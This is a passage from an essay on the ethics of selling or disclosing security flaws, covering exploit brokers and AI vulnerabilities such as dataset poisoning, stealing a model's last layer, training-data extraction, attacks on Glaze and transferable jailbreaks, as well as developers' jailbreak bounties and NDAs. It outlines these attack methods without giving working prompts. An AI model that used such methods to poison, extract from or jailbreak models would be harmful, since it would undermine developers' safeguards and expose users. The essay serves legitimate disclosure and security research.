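This fits the survey better than the low score for reputation suggests, because Akgul and colleagues defined reputation as things like platform points and a following. They counted jobs and business contacts separately, under career opportunities, which scored nearly twice as high. Hunters may therefore want the benefits of a good reputation even if they care little about fame. Five interviewees said a good reputation brought them invitations to private bounty programmes.

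AI researchers have even more to gain from publishing, because papers help them get degrees, jobs and conference invitations. A buyer who wants an exclusive exploit won't let the seller publish it. People who post jailbreaks on social media also give up any chance of a sale, in return for attention.

A researcher who sells could also lose the trust of developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and with it access to unreleased models and the largest jailbreak bounties. Miller's career, however, survived a publicly known sale. He described selling to a US agency in a 2007 paper, and by the following April he was principal analyst at a security company, with a book about to come out. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that he had earned tens of thousands of dollars from companies that buy flaws, including prizes in hacking contests.

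Miller's sale was lawful, and the buyer was his own government. A secret sale to a criminal group or a repressive state would probably damage a researcher's career far more. The risk to a career is therefore a good reason to refuse some buyers but a weak reason to refuse others. It is also a weak reason for someone who works under a false name or has no security career to lose.

### Who gets hurt

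Somebody who buys an exclusive phone exploit plans to break into phones, so the seller can foresee that there will be victims. Whether the sale is wrong depends largely on who the victims are, and sellers have trouble finding that out.

Netragard, a security-testing company that also brokered exploits, thought it knew who Hacking Team's customers were. Its chief executive, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team so in a 2013 email and said Netragard was comfortable working with it, according to eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*. In 2015 Hacking Team's customer list leaked, and it included governments known for human rights abuses. Desautels first cut off Hacking Team and said he had tightened Netragard's vetting, Threatpost reported. Within days he closed the brokering programme. Netragard explained in *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* that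 it could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers. Desautels told eWEEK that he couldn't rely on contracts either.

This is unusually good evidence that sellers lose control of what they sell, because it comes from a broker who believed in the trade and gave up income from it. Brokering was a minor part of the business, though. A freelancer who sells through a broker knows even less than the broker. Tsyrklevich found signs that Toropov had also sold exploits through Netragard's programme.

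People who report flaws can also lose control of their exploits. Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed a developer who had helped write a full exploit that attackers then used against several organisations. He distanced himself from the work afterwards. Another developer they interviewed rarely gives vendors his real exploit code, because he has heard of code appearing online a few days after someone submitted it. But a vendor that receives a report can limit the damage from a leak by writing a patch, while a buyer wants the flaw kept secret.

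Schneier objects to the trade mainly because this secrecy leaves everyone exposed, including people the buyer has no interest in. He also worried that programmers would plant flaws in their employers' products and sell them, and that governments would want widely used software to stay insecure.

The danger to bystanders depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If most flaws stay out of public view for years, as they did in Ablon and Bogart's data, many users of a program with a secretly sold flaw may never be attacked through it. Schneier's point would then be less urgent for any one flaw. Most of the harm would come from the buyer and the buyer's customers, so it would matter even more who they are.

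### Selling to one's own government

Netragard still defended "ethical" zero-day sales after closing its programme. Its main example was the FBI's use of a Firefox zero-day against a child pornography ring, which the agency eventually dismantled. The company wanted the law to hold buyers accountable for how they use exploits, much as American law regulates guns, and said it would probably return to brokering if that happened.

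There is a serious argument for helping police get into suspects' computers. Most people accept that police with a warrant may force open a suspect's door, and for some suspects, searching the computer matters more than entering the home. If the police may search the computer, somebody has to find a way in. A researcher who helps them could prevent more harm than she would by reporting another browser bug.

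Using an exploit differs from forcing a door because it depends on other people's locks staying broken. The FBI's exploit worked only while other Firefox users had the flaw too. An agency can limit this harm by using an exploit briefly and then reporting the flaw, but the seller usually can't make it do so. Exploits can also leak from a supplier that sells only to trusted governments, as Trenchant's did.

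I think a sale is easiest to defend when the buyer is an agency that answers to a court, wants the exploit for a specific purpose, and agrees to report the flaw afterwards. Few documented sales come with evidence of such terms.

Another common defence is that exploits are only tools. One researcher interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues compared an exploit to a knife, which one person uses to feed a family and another uses to kill. He was talking about releasing exploits publicly, which makes them available to defenders too. The comparison is a weaker defence of private sales, because the seller chooses the customer and often promises not to warn the people at risk.

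### Does reporting arm attackers?

Some people think disclosure itself causes harm. Netragard's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* argues that vendors can take months or years to fix a flaw, while attackers can build an exploit from a disclosure within days or hours. Even an unannounced fix helps attackers, because they can use it to find the flaw and exploit it during the patch gap, before users install the fix.

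The facts are right, but they don't support selling. A patch puts slow updaters at greater risk for a while but protects everyone who installs it, whereas a secret sale protects nobody and gives the exploit to someone who wants to use it. If disclosure did more harm than good, the sensible response would be to keep quiet, or to report the flaw and withhold the details. One of the interviewed developers does roughly the latter, waiting a year or two, until everything is fixed, before he publishes a working exploit.

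### "No More Free Bugs"

SC Media's *Software bug researchers hunt green* reports that Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "NO MORE FREE BUGS" during Miller's talk at the CanSecWest hacker conference in March 2009. The three researchers objected to giving vendors valuable work for nothing. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* quotes Miller's reply to an interviewer who asked whether he had reported a flaw in Apple's Safari browser. He said Apple paid its own staff to do the same job, so the work clearly had value.

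That year's CanSecWest hacking contest paid $5,000 for each flaw, but Miller thought one winner could easily have sold his Internet Explorer exploit for $50,000, according to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*. Dai Zovi also complained that vendors sometimes pressured the employers of people who reported flaws, and that these people had no whistle-blower protection. He said vendors that relied on free reports were failing their paying customers by spending too little on finding flaws themselves.

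In *Hugs Not Bugs*, Sutton (2009) described an opposing camp that thought researchers had a moral obligation to give vendors the details of bugs for free. A researcher at the security company Sophos accused Miller of being cavalier about the safety of other people's data. On the security mailing list Dailydave, Julien Tinnes wrote that he could understand why someone would sell a bug, but not why Miller wanted to persuade everyone else to stop reporting directly to vendors.

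Miller (2009) answered that he was "all for responsible disclosure" and only wanted the people doing it to be paid. He reasoned that more people would then look for flaws and report them, making the public safer. In another message, he suggested that the big vendors pay into a fund, perhaps held at CERT, to reward independent researchers.

The campaigners were right that nobody owes a software company free labour. A researcher who finds a flaw in her own time may reasonably ask for payment, or decide to work on something else. But that doesn't entitle her to sell the flaw to someone who will attack the company's customers, who never refused to pay her. Miller's fund would have avoided this problem, because the money would have come from vendors and the flaws would have gone to them. Threatpost's article was less careful, and suggested that researchers whom a vendor wouldn't pay could try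 a government agency "or other buyer".

The campaign's tactics are harder to defend than its complaint. Miller conceded that a reporting strike might not work, and explained that it was meant to hurt vendors by letting attackers exploit more flaws, which would have hurt users first. Rutkowska (2009), another security researcher, saw no reason for vendors to start paying or even to care. If Schneier is right that users bear most of the harm from a flaw, her doubt was reasonable.

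Vendors did start paying, though. In 2007 Microsoft said that credit was enough, but by 2013 it was offering up to $100,000 for exploits that got past its protections, according to a security expert quoted in Wheeler (2013). Nobody knows how much the campaign contributed to this change. AI developers now pay for some flaws too, so the campaign's complaint applies mainly to flaws they exclude or pay little for.

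### When the vendor ignores or underpays

The hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey ranked unresponsive vendors as their biggest problem and unsatisfactory responses, such as a lower reward than they expected, second. Legal threats ranked second to last of the 16 problems. One interviewee said that exploiting bugs himself became more attractive when a programme frustrated him. Two others said they might not report a possible flaw, to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope.

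When a vendor doesn't reply, a researcher loses some of her reasons for reporting a flaw. She gets no bounty and can't expect a job offer from the company, and she has already had the fun of finding the flaw. But the main reason not to sell still holds, because the people whose phones or accounts a buyer would break into had no part in ignoring her. If she hasn't signed an NDA, she can also still publish, which may help her career because other employers can read what she found.

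So being ignored weakens a researcher's reason to keep a flaw private more than her reason not to sell it. Several people in this position have published instead of selling. The former exploit seller interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues once reported a flaw to Microsoft and felt that the company didn't care. He put his script online, and by his account a patch arrived through Windows Update three days later.

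In 2002 a member of SNOsoft, a research group co-founded by Desautels, published an exploit for Hewlett-Packard's Tru64 operating system because the company had known about the flaw for many months without acting. HP threatened the group under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, citing fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison, but backed down after the group made the threat public. Netragard, which Desautels later founded, argues that disclosure arms attackers, but it acknowledges that publication forced HP to produce a fix in this case.

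Others wait until they can find someone to tell. Carlini wrote in a 2024 essay that he had held on to a moderately serious flaw in Malaysia's immigration system for a few months because he couldn't find anyone to report it to, and he asked readers for a contact. SpaceXAI ignored Barton-Cooper, who later wrote publicly about how badly jailbreak disclosure works.

Underpayment is different, because by then the vendor has the flaw and may already be fixing it, and the researcher can't sell an exploit for long if a patch is on its way. Her resentment affects what she does with the next flaw. Hunters in the survey cared about rewards and about whether a programme had a reputation for being pleasant to work with, so a vendor that pays too little may lose them to another vendor's programme before it loses them to a broker. Either way, its users are worse off because fewer people are looking for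 flaws in its products.

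## When should a machine-learning flaw be kept private, and when published at once?

In his 2024 essay, Carlini proposed that the easier a flaw is to patch, the longer its finder should wait before publishing it. If nobody can patch it, waiting only adds victims, so the finder should publish at once.

His example of an easy patch is a bug in a web server. The developers fix it on their own machines, and the bug can't hurt anyone after that, even if users install nothing. At the other extreme, he imagines a break in AES, a cipher that protects a large share of the world's stored data. Engineers could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already copied encrypted files could now read them. The finder might warn a few important users first, but waiting any longer would lead more people to trust a broken cipher.

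Carlini acknowledges that patchability isn't the only consideration. The Berkeley enrolment flaw was technically easy to patch, but no fix was coming. He still kept it private because students couldn't stop using the system. Early publication helps only if the people at risk can act on the warning.

Publishing can also be useful after a flaw is fixed. For his first research paper, Carlini and his future PhD adviser found that more than half of the Chrome browser extensions they studied were open to attack. The developers fixed those bugs, but the two researchers still published because other people would keep making the same kinds of mistakes in new extensions.

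### Why models are hard to patch

A programmer can remove an ordinary bug by correcting the piece of code that contains it. A model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can train the model on a known attack, but a slightly different attack may still work. In a January 2025 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Carlini said that researchers had been trying to solve adversarial examples for ten years and that another 90 days would not help. He might tell the developer as a courtesy, and the developer might add a filter for that one attack, but the weakness would remain.

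Flaws can also transfer between models. Companies train on similar data with similar methods, so an attack developed on one model may work on others the attacker has never used. A flaw in an image library shared by dozens of photo programs creates a similar problem, but with AI models, nobody has a list of the affected products. A researcher who tells one company, and publishes as soon as it has a fix, may expose the customers of several others.

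With open-weight models, the developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, since many users update late but still want the fix. With a jailbreak, the person who would have to install the fix is the one who wants to misuse the model.

### Poisoned image collections

Many of the large image collections that developers use for training are lists of web addresses and captions, without the pictures themselves, which would be expensive to store and might infringe copyright. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten of these collections and found that some addresses belonged to domains that had lapsed. Anyone who bought those domains could choose what later downloaders received from them. For $60, an attacker could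 have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two collections with hundreds of millions each. The researchers replaced far fewer in their own copy of one collection, 1,000 out of about 400 million, and the resulting model misidentified a chosen image 60% of the time.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten collections about the flaw. Six now publish a hash of each picture, so downloaders can check that the file hasn't changed since the maintainers first saw it. The researchers also added this check to the most popular download program, which made about three-quarters of the requests they observed. According to Carlini's essay, the fix was released before they went public.

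The patch, which rejects any picture that no longer matches its original hash, also discards harmless pictures, because website owners often resize or re-encode them. One collection originally had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes, so a downloader who insisted on a match would have lost about 60% of the pictures still available.

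The researchers also warned Wikipedia about a related flaw. Developers train models on periodic copies of the site, and a vandal who knows when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Volunteers may repair the live page within minutes, but the copy keeps the vandalism. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, if nothing else stopped him. Wikipedia could hold back future copies until moderators' corrections come in, but it can't correct copies people already have.

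Waiting was justified because the maintainers could protect future downloads, though nobody could repair copies already downloaded. Publication mattered because the next dataset would have a different maintainer, whom the researchers could not have warned privately. Even publication worked imperfectly, since three datasets released after the paper still had no hashes of their images.

### A model's last layer, taken with permission

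The theft of part of OpenAI's models was closer to an ordinary software flaw. A language model represents the text it has read so far as a list of a few thousand numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a large matrix to give every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next:

scores = W × (internal numbers)

The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but the scores can vary in only as many independent directions as there are internal numbers. Someone who sees enough scores can therefore work out how many internal numbers the model uses (its width) and then recover the matrix W up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google kept these details secret, but customers could get enough information about the scores through the companies' APIs to find them.

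Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the width of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that recovering the last layer of one version of that model would cost under $2,000, but didn't do it, to protect OpenAI's security.

OpenAI had agreed to the experiment in writing, as the last section described. It confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they left the width of gpt-3.5-turbo out of the paper, though they printed the widths of three older models OpenAI was retiring. They told every company they knew to be vulnerable, and sent the paper to others that a variant of the attack might affect. Carlini told Latent Space that the vulnerable companies had the usual 90 days.

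OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in that time, mainly to stop customers from combining two features, one that adjusts the scores and one that reports them. Some customers were unhappy to lose the combination. Carlini saw the change as progress, because companies had seldom taken an attack from his field seriously enough to make a product less useful in response.

A ninety-day embargo was about right here. The companies needed time to change products that customers relied on, and stealing one layer had no immediate practical consequences. A much longer one would have achieved little, since another group published the same flaw a week later. The change made the attack harder and more expensive but did not rule it out, because the researchers had already worked out slower versions that needed less information.

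### ChatGPT's memorised text

On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and produce text that was sometimes copied word for word from its training data. They spent $200 to recover more than ten thousand passages. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) at the end of November.

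The 90 days began when the researchers reported the flaw, seven weeks after they discovered it. They may have needed that time to confirm the finding, since they checked the output against nine terabytes of web text. But in early August several other people noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly. None of them realised that the text came from the training data. Anyone who had would have known about the flaw weeks before OpenAI did. A finder who wants to protect users should probably send a preliminary report and do the careful measurement while the vendor works on a fix.

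Carlini waited to publish because OpenAI could change the interface through which the attack worked. That would block one way of extracting the memorised text, but the text would stay in the model until OpenAI retrained or replaced it. The attack also showed how hard it is to tell whether such a patch has worked. ChatGPT had seemed to memorise almost nothing in ordinary conversation, yet it produced training data 150 times as often under the attack.

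Nasr and colleagues also extracted hundreds of thousands of memorised passages from each of nine open models. They told the developers, who couldn't change copies already on other people's computers. Carlini normally publishes attacks of this kind immediately, because if he waited, somebody else might train a model on medical records or private messages and release it without knowing that the data could be extracted.

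### Glaze

Glaze is a free tool from computer scientist Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago. Some people train image models on an artist's work to produce pictures in the same style, and artists fear losing customers to these imitations. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They cleaned the protected pictures with ordinary image-processing software, trained a model on them, and asked people to compare its imitations with those of a model trained on unprotected pictures. With the best cleaning method, people preferred the imitation from protected art more than 40% of the time for the typical artist, compared with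 the roughly 50% expected if the protection made no difference. Even when the researchers made no attempt to remove Glaze, people preferred 30% of the imitations from protected art, while the tool's original evaluation implied at most 10%.

The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits. Artists might have noticed differences that the workers missed, but the artists' customers, whom an imitator wants to win over, might miss them too.

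Carlini, one of the four researchers, sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but the researchers didn't delay the paper for a patch. Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which resists the specific attacks in the paper.

Zhao attacked Carlini in messages on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. By Carlini's account, Zhao believes that Carlini doesn't care about improving security. Carlini answered that he spends a lot of time limiting the damage his work might do, and that in this case delaying disclosure would have caused damage. Once an artist posts a protected picture, a forger can save it, wait months for somebody to break the protection, and then train a model on it. A new version of Glaze can't protect that saved copy, and each day of delay would have led more artists to post pictures with the weak protection.

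Glaze's developers made a more substantial objection in a public note. They thanked the researchers for testing the tool and for telling them first, but rejected what they took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argued that antivirus programs and spam filters are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. They said that artists are being harmed now, understand that attackers and defenders will keep responding to each other, and will protect their pictures again when a new version comes out. The developers also found that the attack often spoiled faces and textured art, which would make the imitations worse.

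Carlini's argument about timing is stronger. An update to Glaze can't protect pictures a forger has already saved, whereas an update to a spam filter protects the same inbox from future spam. Glaze's developers may still be right that the tool is worth using. An artist who has to post her work to find clients loses little by adding weak protection. An artist who would otherwise have kept her work offline may be worse off, because Glaze gave her false confidence. Hönig and colleagues worry about this second group, but nobody has measured how large it is. Both groups needed to know how well the tool worked.

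Artists may not have heard the warning, though. In 2025 a different team presented LightShed, another method for removing this kind of protection (TU Darmstadt, *Light in the darkness*, 2025). By then, artists had downloaded Glaze and a related tool almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. The case for immediate publication depends on the warning reaching the people who need it, and a research paper is a poor way to reach illustrators.

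### One jailbreak, several companies

The best-known early example of attacks transferring between language models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published in July 2023 by Andy Zou and colleagues, including Carlini. They used a program to find strings of apparent gibberish that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on hosted models that the program had never had access to. The strings got past the safeguards of Google's PaLM 2 for about two-thirds of the requests, but those of Anthropic's Claude 2 for only about 2%, so transfer was not guaranteed.

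The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They published the full method because it was simple, resembled earlier work, and was within reach of any determined team. They also thought it would do little extra harm at the time, since people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. Wired reported that the companies blocked the strings in the paper but had no general defence against others like them.

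The paper therefore described two flaws, only one of which could be patched. A few weeks' warning was enough for developers to block particular strings, but no normal embargo would have been long enough to fix the underlying weakness. Meta was in the worst position, because it had released its models' weights and couldn't block anything on copies other people were running.

Publishing an attack method can do harm even if somebody else would eventually have found it, because attackers get it sooner. How much this matters depends on what they can do with it in the meantime. In 2023 a jailbroken chatbot was not much use to someone planning a serious crime. Today's models can help with much more, so deciding whether to publish would be harder now.

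### How quickly can developers fix jailbreaks now?

Anthropic said in its May 2025 report on safeguards that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. It said an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks to months.

Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak for its protected models would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That forecast depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how fast Anthropic fixes them. For it to hold, a new jailbreak can become public at most once every 50 to 100 days if each fix takes ten days, or once every five to ten days if each fix takes one.

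Anthropic's evidence for quick repair is a test in which retrained classifiers stopped nearly all later attacks. Those attacks came from the same testing exercise as the ones used for retraining, so a new technique might succeed more often. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked on one advanced biology test from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thought more training examples could correct. It also conceded that some attacks would bypass these defences entirely and require a different kind of protection.

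Later evidence suggests that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find but can't get rid of them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Many of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. That December the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the time its experts needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The large numbers of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in 2026 also suggest that some developers' systems still have many left to find.

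Under Carlini's rule, the right embargo for a jailbreak depends on the repair it needs. If a classifier update will stop it, two or three weeks should be enough for one company to make and test the change. If the jailbreak reveals a deeper weakness, 90 days is more reasonable. Before publishing, the finder should also try it on other companies' models, or ask someone else to, because another affected company may need longer to fix it.

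The rule gives little reason to keep a flaw secret once every affected company has a fix. Anthropic's NDA can keep a jailbreak private even after the company has fixed it. The justification would have to be that the jailbreak might still work elsewhere or help someone invent another. Both risks are real but shrink as companies repair their models, so they justify a long embargo better than a permanent one.

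### When no waiting period helps

In the same Machine Learning Street Talk interview on Metacast, Carlini said that people who work in biology had suggested comparing AI flaws to new pathogens instead. If someone found out how to make a new pathogen, giving the world 90 days' notice would be pointless, because nobody can patch the human body. He wasn't sure whether AI flaws were more like this or more like software bugs. He leaned towards software, but admitted that this was the field he came from.

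Applied mechanically, his rule would require the finder to publish at once because nobody can patch the flaw, which would be a terrible result here. The rule works for a broken cipher because people can stop using the cipher, and for Glaze because artists can stop posting, but nobody can opt out of being vulnerable to a disease. Publication would help attackers and give everyone else a warning they couldn't use, so the question is whether to publish the method at all.

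Publishing some AI flaws lets people protect themselves. A hospital that learns about training-data extraction can decide not to train a model on its records, and a company that learns about prompt injection can keep an assistant away from its email. But if a jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, private reporting makes sense because the developer can still improve the safeguards or, at worst, withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer can't fix or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

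For an open-weight model, though, publishing a jailbreak may be less dangerous than publishing the answers it produces. People already know how to remove such a model's safeguards, so another jailbreak adds little. The answers could add a lot, and so could a demonstration that the model gives good advice on a particular weapon, because attackers would then know which model to download.

A researcher can publish a useful report on a jailbreak without printing the prompt or the answers. She can say that it exists, which models it affects and how reliably it works. But outsiders then can't check her work, and a company may dismiss the flaw as theoretical, as software vendors did in the 1990s. An independent expert could test the jailbreak privately and vouch for her findings.

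Keeping a flaw private is also riskier when other people are likely to find it. Some defences lie outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers ask for, and health agencies can prepare for a particular threat. If a private warning lets them do that, it serves the same purpose as giving a software company time to patch, though the work may take years instead of 90 days.

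In early 2025, Carlini expected the field to agree on norms for such cases within a year or two. In 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called jailbreak disclosure broken. For open-weight models, the most useful time to report a dangerous flaw is before release, while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

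## Where can an AI flaw be reported, and what happens to the report?

A researcher who decides to report a jailbreak privately still has to find a company that will take the report. Suppose she has a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from the chatbots of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. She has no contacts at any of them and has never belonged to a private bounty programme. What happens to her report depends on which company she writes to first and whether she will sign an NDA.

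### Public bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks

Someone who finds an AI flaw will probably start with the companies' public bug bounties, because those are the easiest channels to find. Anthropic's May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports at a separate email address and asks for enough detail to repeat the attack. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the policy doesn't make clear whether that includes jailbreak reports.

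OpenAI has two public programmes, a security bounty and a safety bounty. On the security bounty's Bugcrowd page in 2024, the company told researchers to report problems with a model's answers through a separate form. The safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that gives a direct path to harming users and has a specific fix.

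Weapon instructions might qualify for that exception, but the programme has rewarded few reports so far. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six in the programme's history. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Excluding jailbreaks would also keep the number of rewarded reports down.

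Meta restricts its bounty to privacy and security problems such as training-data extraction, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In 2024 Microsoft typically paid nothing for an attack on its AI products if only the attacker saw the result. That rule makes sense for ordinary software, where someone who attacks only their own session hurts nobody else. But a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions endangers other people even if only the attacker sees the output.

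### Google's feedback buttons

Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks too, though the company encourages people to report them in other ways, SecurityWeek reported in October 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those ways for their August 2026 essay. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the answer is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that it may not act on it. Both routes are for reporting a particular answer, and neither gives a researcher a place to describe a method that produces thousands of such answers.

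Google says it excludes such problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which a reward programme doesn't suit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's test of retrained classifiers supports their claim, at least for companies that use classifiers. OpenAI's decision to pay for biological jailbreaks also supports it, because OpenAI had once given much the same reason as Google for not paying.

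Google's case is stronger for the many jailbreaks that only produce rude or misleading answers, but that doesn't explain why a researcher who finds a dangerous one has nowhere to describe it.

Google has also had trouble checking reports. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the same input may not produce the same answer twice. When staff test a reported attack and it fails, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, staff who try it 20 times have about an 82% chance of never seeing it work. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company notices him first. A jailbreak can therefore be dangerous even if the company can't easily confirm it.

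### An email to SpaceXAI

In February 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) directed reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection to a safety mailbox, separate from its security bounty. In *Trust & Safety*, the company promises to take every report seriously.

Barton-Cooper had sent his October 2025 report to that mailbox and received only an automatic reply. Somebody may have read the email and acted on it, but a finder who hears nothing more can't tell whether the company is working on a fix and so can't sensibly decide how long to wait before publishing.

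Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that if a developer documents a risk, the record could help an injured person prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but nothing shows that it influenced SpaceXAI. Ignoring reports would also be a poor defence, because the researcher keeps a copy of her email and a court could still learn that she had warned the company.

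### Programmes that do take jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI have the only programmes that pay for jailbreaks of their own models, and both are private. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Since 27 July 2026 its biology programme has covered GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5, so someone who jailbreaks an older model that people still use may not be paid. OpenAI tells participants when the scope changes again.

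If neither company accepts our researcher, she can still get a report to Anthropic through a public form or the email address in its security policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that she has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about biological or chemical weapons therefore seems too strong for Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* still offered the form, through which anyone could submit a universal jailbreak that revealed information about biological threats. According to the forum post, the form dates from May 2025 and included a test question. Anthropic promised to reply within seven days if it found that a submission had succeeded, but she has no assurance that the company will pay her or fix the flaw by a certain date.

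Anthropic has different rules for jailbreaks that help with hacking. After a dispute with the US government over its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme doesn't pay, and anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

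They think Anthropic opened this programme because of outside pressure, since the biological risk is at least as serious. Pressure probably did matter, but another possible reason is that a vendor can patch a software flaw found with the help of a cyber jailbreak, while no equivalent patch can protect people from a new pathogen. That difference would justify more secrecy about what a biological jailbreak reveals, but not making researchers apply before they can report one on clear terms.

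| Company | Jailbreaks in its public bounties? | Other routes | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Email; public form for biology; private biology bounty; open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | January–August 2026 |
| OpenAI | No, with possible exceptions | Form for reporting content; private biology bounty | March–July 2026 |
| Google | No | Feedback button; legal complaint form | October 2025–August 2026 |
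| Meta | No | None specifically for jailbreaks | August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | No | Email | February–August 2026 |

She could also go to 0din, the independent programme that pays for jailbreaks of other companies' models. In June 2026, 0din's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reported that the programme already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 when one researcher's jailbreak made the news.

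### What researchers sign away

If Anthropic accepts her into its private bounty program, the NDA covers her jailbreak, the test questions, the classifiers and the names of other participants. She needs Anthropic's permission to publish the jailbreak, but Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever she submits, indefinitely and without asking her.

There is a good case for some of this secrecy. Detailed answers about a biological weapon stay dangerous after the company has fixed the model that gave them. Readers could infer from the test questions which information the company worries about most, and details of the classifiers could help future attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a flaw before it is fixed could cause serious harm.

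They object that the NDAs go far beyond this and never expire. Under the older customs, a researcher agreed to an embargo of a few months and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but the researcher could describe her work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. She could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would protect nearly all the information that needs protecting. The company would mainly lose the ability to hide that somebody had got past its safeguards, which the public has a strong interest in knowing.

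### Who else may she tell?

Because her jailbreak works on four companies' models, an NDA with one of them could stop her from warning the other three. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, and Anthropic's own rules conflict. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. In its public security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports, but also asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw without its written permission. The terms of its private jailbreak bounty have no exception for other developers.

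She would be safer telling all four companies before she signs anything. If she has already signed, she can ask for written permission.

If a jailbreak still works on other companies' models after one company fixes it, those companies need to hear about it. The company that receives the report could tell them itself, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this agreement. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

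### Grading behind closed doors

The company then decides how serious the jailbreak is and what to pay, if anything. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the full rubric for its biology bounty, so a researcher can't predict or check the decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company has a reason to rate reports as less serious than they are, because it likes to advertise that its models withstood outside testing.

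Experienced testers have this problem too. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

A developer can't safely publish the whole rubric, however. In the tests described in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, graders gave points for particular technical details that an unprotected model often included in its answers. A complete list of those details would be partial instructions. The developer could still publish how many questions a jailbreak has to answer, how many points count as a pass, and how the score determines the bounty. It could also show the full rubric to an independent expert who hears appeals, which Barton-Cooper and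 Gleave recommend.

### Going to CERT/CC

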